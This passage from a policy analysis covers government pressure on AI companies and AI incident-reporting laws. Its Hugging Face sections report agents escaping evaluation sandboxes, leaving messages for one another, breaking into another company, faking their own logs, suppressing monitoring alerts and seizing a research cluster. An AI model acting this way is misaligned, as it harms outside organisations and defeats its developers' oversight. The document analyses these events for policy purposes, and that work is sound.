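The model fits the other two cases less well. Anthropic refused a demand despite severe stated consequences for refusing, and OpenAI accepted one that had no stated consequences for refusing.

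For Anthropic, L included more than money. The company argued that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and a company that has attracted staff and customers through its principles can lose both if it abandons those principles. Anthropic may also have expected Hegseth to back down or the courts to step in.

OpenAI had good reason to think refusing would be expensive, even though nobody had publicly threatened the company. The Commerce Department had just shown that it could take a competitor's models off the market in an evening. Suppose, using invented figures, that a voluntary delay would cost a company $50 million and a government order would cost it $1 billion. The company does better to accept the delay if it thinks refusing carries more than a 5% chance of an order. L was probably small too, because many people would think it reasonable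 to let the government test a model with strong hacking skills before its public release.

Publicity doesn't seem to have changed either company's choice. Anthropic had been privately refusing the Pentagon's term since the previous fall, so press coverage can't have caused its refusal, though it may have made backing down more embarrassing. Before the news came out, OpenAI told its staff that it would comply, and it did not change its mind afterwards.

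There is little sign that publicity softened the government's demands either. The Pentagon kept insisting on its term. Anthropic won some relief in California, but through a lawsuit rather than publicity. The lawsuit also made public the emails and Michael's memo, which reveal far more about the dispute than a line in a transparency report would have.

The Pentagon case may also have changed C for other companies. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. A company that has seen this may give in before officials make any demand, leaving it with no demand to report.

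### Proposals to make officials report

Federal law already makes companies disclose some of their lobbying of the government. Anthropic's lobbying disclosures for the first quarter of 2026 list Pentagon purchasing, supply-chain risk and "acceptable use policy" among the topics it raised with lawmakers, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). No equivalent filing lists what the Pentagon asked of Anthropic.

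Most proposals to fill this gap began with social media, in response to worries that officials were privately pressing platforms to remove lawful posts. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Andrew Grossman and Kristin Shapiro proposed that officials disclose such contacts to the White House budget office, which would publish them. Platforms would then tell the affected users. Will Duffield of Cato restated the argument and drafted a bill based on it in a 2023 essay for the Knight Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University.

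Duffield sees two advantages in requiring disclosure of jawboning rather than simply banning it. Users would find out that it had happened, which they now rarely do unless someone sues. And nobody would have to decide in advance where persuasion ends and coercion begins, which courts and Congress have struggled to do.

The draft bill would require an official to report a request by the end of the next business day, giving their name, the action they wanted and the speech that prompted it. The budget office would publish the report within another business day, without identifying the affected person. An official who failed to report could lose their job or pay up to $10,000. The bill also covers officials who have someone else make the request.

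It would not have covered any of the three demands on Anthropic and OpenAI, since it applies only to requests to limit someone's service because of their protected speech or associations. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on a service, the White House offices were worried about what GPT-5.6 could do, and the Commerce Department's order was based on nationality. Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic might have been covered if the California court is right about the motive, but he had already announced it on X.

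The JAWBONE Act's logging rule is broader, but it exempts an agency's own official use of a system, which would probably exclude the Pentagon's demand. It's also unclear whether a request to delay a model concerns what the model says.

A House discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would do much less. Section 141 of the draft, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released, would require the Secretary of Commerce to study jawboning of AI companies. The Cato Institute objects that Congress already has plenty of research on the problem and should instead require officials to disclose their contacts, with protection for classified and private information. A study could be useful because nobody knows how often officials make such requests of AI companies. But the Commerce Department is a poor choice to run it because it issued the order against Fable 5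 and Mythos 5.

Cato also argues that export controls can harm speech much more than pressure over particular statements can. The export order shows a limit of disclosure-only duties, because it was a formal act that became public within hours. A disclosure duty might have made the department explain its decision, but it would not have made it any easier for Anthropic to refuse.

### Who reports, and what counts

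If officials have to report their demands, the company doesn't have to accuse a government that can punish it. But officials who apply improper pressure have the most to hide, and a $10,000 fine may not worry someone acting on a cabinet secretary's instructions. Companies know what officials asked of them but may fear retaliation, and OpenAI's post suggests that they will describe the demands mildly. Requiring both to report separately would probably be best, because an auditor could then compare the two sets of records.

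The draft bill defines a request as any "order, demand, proposal, suggestion, or encouragement" to consider or take an action. A similarly broad definition for AI models would cover a lot of ordinary customer service. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this. A simple count would include this as a government demand to loosen a model's safeguards, followed by full compliance, just as it would if Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon's demand.

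A narrower rule could cover only requests that come with a threat, but it would exclude OpenAI's case, because any pressure OpenAI felt came from what had happened to Anthropic. A better rule might record every request to change or withhold a model and state separately whether it was binding, what reason the official gave, and whether the official mentioned any consequence. Readers could then ignore routine requests.

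Some requests will involve secrets. Part of the Pentagon dispute concerned an Anthropic executive's questions about how a contractor had used Claude in a military operation abroad, and a public log could not describe that operation in detail. But Hegseth had put the central demand, the "any lawful use" requirement, in a public memo in January. Agencies could often publish the terms they want from AI companies without saying anything about operations, and send the rest to a congressional committee. The log would also have to cover conversations, since the Commerce Department's letter gave no specifics and Anthropic received the evidence only verbally.

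The most serious objection is that disclosure would discourage useful cooperation on safety. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities for officials before launch. Engineers and officials may be less frank with each other if a summary of their discussions will appear online two days later. Publishing details of a jailbreak before the company has fixed it could also help attackers.

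A longer delay would deal with much of this, as would a rule that covers officials' requests to a company but not the testers' findings. Unexplained orders may also discourage cooperation. If RANE's account is right, Amazon reported a security problem to the government, which responded by shutting off a competitor's models for everyone. The next company that finds a jailbreak in its own model may hesitate to tell officials, even if nobody publishes the conversation.

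## AI incident reporting laws

An incident report is a provider's notice to an authority that its AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm. California and the European Union already require such reports, and New York will from January 2027. These laws cover the companies' own failures rather than government demands, but they show how AI companies respond when they are legally required to disclose something embarrassing. The laws' first serious test came in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

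### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with extremely large amounts of computing power. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to follow California's text closely. The EU AI Act's reporting duty applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the EU law.

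| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Largely the same list | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law. The code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches |
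| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What becomes public | Anonymized yearly summary, from 2027 | Yearly report by the new office | No duty to publish the reports |
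| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duty since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |

California sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law's reporting section, reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, calls for a short form that covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

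The public can't obtain these reports through records requests. The state may pass them to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may get copies with alleged trade secrets blacked out. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

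SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, so the law goes beyond disclosure. But the developer writes that framework, so it largely sets its own rules.

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. In mid-2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would alert Congress to the most serious cases within 48 hours. Collab365 Spaces' *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures* describes the proposal as a draft with no stated penalties.

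### Would a government demand count as an incident?

Incident reporting laws almost never change how AI providers respond to government demands. Suppose Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the military had then used Claude to choose a target and killed people by mistake. If the military's use was lawful, SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report the deaths, however many there were. The law covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", but the model would have done what its operators wanted. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but its definition of that term excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government".

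SB 53 could indirectly expose a government demand. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If officials persuaded a company to drop a safeguard that its framework promised, readers might notice the change. But the justification would not have to mention the officials, and many safeguards don't appear in a framework.

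In the EU, a serious incident must be "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", so a minister's request to a provider does not qualify by itself. If the provider removed a safeguard at the minister's request and this led to a breach of discrimination law, the provider might have to report the breach. The code calls for a root cause analysis, which could include the minister's request. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, so it would not cover a European equivalent of the Pentagon dispute. None of the three laws covers an ordinary government demand for a user's chats.

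Legislators could add government demands to these lists, but the reports would still go to a government. California's emergency office would be a reasonable recipient for reports of federal demands because it isn't under federal control, although it could forward them to federal officials. Moran's draft would be much worse for this purpose because it would send reports to the Commerce Department. In June, that department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models, and a report of that order would only tell the department what it already knew.

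### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. For the test, OpenAI had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards and put the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages, and used that server to reach the internet and leave messages for one another.

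Agents that were stuck on a task then looked for the answers elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Some agents guessed that Hugging Face stored useful data and broke in using exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

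| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after agents crashed the package server, then fixed some flaws and resumed testing |
| From 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigated a security alert and linked its agents to the breach |
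| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement |
| 4 August | A coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI |
| 24 August | Alabama announced a subpoena |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent one |
| End of September | California served a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sued |

OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were responsible for the hack. A spokesperson said the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. None of these communications was a report under SB 53. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for one.

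No one died or was physically injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so only the clause about models that deceive their developer could have applied. That clause covers deception "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which KQED reads as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. This reading is debatable because ExploitGym tests whether a model can hack software, not whether it will deceive OpenAI. The independent investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A stricter official could have argued that this was deception outside a test designed to elicit it, and that it also met the clause's requirement of a materially increased catastrophic risk.

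The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and it might have applied here. The model that drove the attack was for internal use only, which makes it less certain that OpenAI had to report, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The EU doesn't have to publish these reports, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

A law that covered near misses might have done more good than one that required a report in August. If OpenAI had had to report any loss of control within 15 days, and the late-May sightings had counted as discovery, its report would have been due around mid-June, about a month before the attack. But the deadline would have helped only if someone had recognized the incident, and OpenAI says the managers who handled the July security incident didn't know how significant the message board was.

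### Letters, subpoenas and a lawsuit

The attorneys general's letter, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), criticized OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. Members of Congress also demanded records, with little success. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) then issued a subpoena, which has more legal force than a letter.

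California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation before he subpoenaed OpenAI, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI's models had also gained unauthorized access to government websites in Australia and the United States. On 30 September, OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organizations about "misaligned activity" by its models.

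The Federal Trade Commission also investigated Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer-protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, so a demand for safety information may also push a company to change its product.

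Bonta's subpoena seems to have produced one important fact and little else. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and otherwise supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the office and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

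According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI's August account instead says that its own monitoring raised the alarm and that it then notified Hugging Face. If the August account is right, OpenAI's monitoring did detect the loss of control, but a week late.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public and misled people about its safeguards. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the risky practices. The state could therefore act under general laws against deception and dangerous conduct even though the hack fell outside its AI law.

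### What changed at OpenAI, and why

OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July. It then locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed large training runs, built more isolated sandboxes and used more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

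SB 53 didn't require an incident report, so a required report can't have caused any of this. California's subpoena came too late to explain the changes of July and August. The simplest explanation for the first changes is that OpenAI was alarmed. Its agents had also taken full control of one of its own research clusters, which any company would want to stop even if no outsider ever learned of it. OpenAI says the later tightening was also partly a response to the abilities of its upcoming Astra model, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls.

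Publicity probably had more effect on what OpenAI disclosed. Hugging Face had already announced the breach, so if OpenAI had kept quiet, someone else might have named it first. On 24 July, while AI executives were demanding details, OpenAI promised to publish a technical report, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's. The timing suggests that one company's disclosure made it easier, or more urgent, for others to look for breakouts and disclose them, though they might have done so anyway.

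Voluntary disclosure also let OpenAI limit what outside evaluators reviewed. METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, agreed to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July and not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or investigation had worked. OpenAI later fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of the three said they had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation.

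On 21 August, in the last days of the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. It wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face attack, but probably not the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California needed to do.

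### Thin filings under the training-data law

Another California law, AB 2013, shows that a company can address every required category and still disclose little. Since January 2026, it has required developers of public generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering 12 categories such as sources, copyright and personal information. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic addressed all 12 categories in their first filings without naming any datasets.

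They listed general types of data instead, such as public information, data from partners, users' data and synthetic data. Both said their data "may include" copyrighted material, which anyone following the lawsuits against them already knew. An author could not tell from these statements whether a particular book was in the training data.

Such vague summaries may be legal, since the law allows estimates and general descriptions and doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. Companies also have a plausible reason for caution, because competitors could learn from a precise list. But once two leading companies have filed vague summaries without penalty, another company has little reason to write a better one. The "short and plain statement" on California's incident form could be similarly vague. For example, "A model accessed external systems during testing" would be an accurate but unhelpful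 description of the Hugging Face attack.

In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53's publication duties when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and Fortune (2026) reports that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Six months later Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

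### Can a government make a company publish?

xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing among other things that it violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people and companies to speak. Much depends on which of three tests a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set them out:

- Strict scrutiny, the test from Twitter's case over national-security demands, is the usual one when a law dictates what someone must say. Few laws pass it.
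- Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the easiest to pass. It allows the government to compel purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures that reasonably relate to a substantial interest and aren't unduly burdensome.

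On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models on the market, so strict scrutiny did not apply. Bernal applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. It was too early to say whether the law demanded more than necessary, and Bernal warned that xAI might still win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the case was pending in June.

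In 2024 that court blocked another Californian disclosure law, which made social media companies report on how they moderate topics such as hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a Californian law requiring online services to report on risks to children, because the law made them give opinions about what content is harmful.

SB 53's public safety frameworks could face a similar challenge, since they contain a company's judgments about which risks are catastrophic and how to manage them. Its incident reporting duty seems more likely to survive in court because the reports mostly concern facts and go confidentially to an agency, whereas the cases Sokhansanj and Arnold discuss mainly involve speech to the public. But that confidentiality also means customers and reporters can't use the reports.

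A law requiring AI providers to publish government demands would probably be easiest to defend in court if it covered only dates, numbers, legal grounds and outcomes. Customers could use those facts to compare providers, and Bernal gave that reason for treating AB 2013 as commercial speech. A law that made companies label demands "improper" or "censorship" would force them to take a position and would be much easier to challenge. Even a requirement to publish only counts might be open to challenge, because a company could argue that demands about immigration agents or autonomous weapons are too controversial for the most lenient legal test.

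### Shared learning or paperwork?

Reports can be useful even if they never deter anyone. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes its package server software, about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited, giving JFrog a chance to protect other customers. OpenAI also found that agents given apparently impossible tasks kept trying riskier methods instead of giving up. Other labs can use that finding to redesign their own tests. Singer and colleagues similarly see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence on AI risks, so that legislators don't have to choose between acting without evidence and waiting for a disaster.

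This is a good argument for detailed reports that other people can read, but a much weaker one for California's system. The useful lessons from Hugging Face came from long technical accounts that OpenAI and its investigators published voluntarily. The state's yearly summary will combine incidents and omit companies' names and anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity. An unpatched flaw could be a year old by the time the summary appears.

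Companies also have reasons not to report. Bonta's lawsuit cites both OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another lab could reasonably advise against publishing similarly frank findings. SB 53's reporting deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report.

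Reported incidents can therefore be a misleading measure of safety. If N is the number of incidents, d the share a company detects and r the share of detected incidents it reports, then

reports = N × d × r

Suppose a company has 100 incidents, detects 20% of them and reports half of those, which makes 10 reports. The next year it has 50 incidents and detects 80% of them. It still reports half of those it detects, so it files 20 reports, and its record looks twice as bad even though the company is much safer. The Toxics Release Inventory had the opposite problem, because a plant's reported releases could fall without any drop in pollution.

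Aviation encourages reporting partly by separating it from punishment. NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalize pilots for accidental violations they report promptly. AI companies might be more open under a similar arrangement. But pilots usually share the danger of their own serious mistakes because they are on the plane, while OpenAI's agents did their damage at other organizations. Immunity for a company that has lost control of its agents more than 80 times would remove one of the few outside pressures on it to prevent further incidents. A compromise would be to keep promptly filed reports from being used in lawsuits while leaving companies liable for the harm itself.

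The other risk is that the required reports falsely reassure people. Bauer-Kahan said that when SB 53 passed, none of the frontier companies' models had met its reporting thresholds. If regulators keep reading the definition as they did in August, the first yearly summary could contain few incidents or none, even though it would cover the year in which hundreds of AI agents attacked another company.
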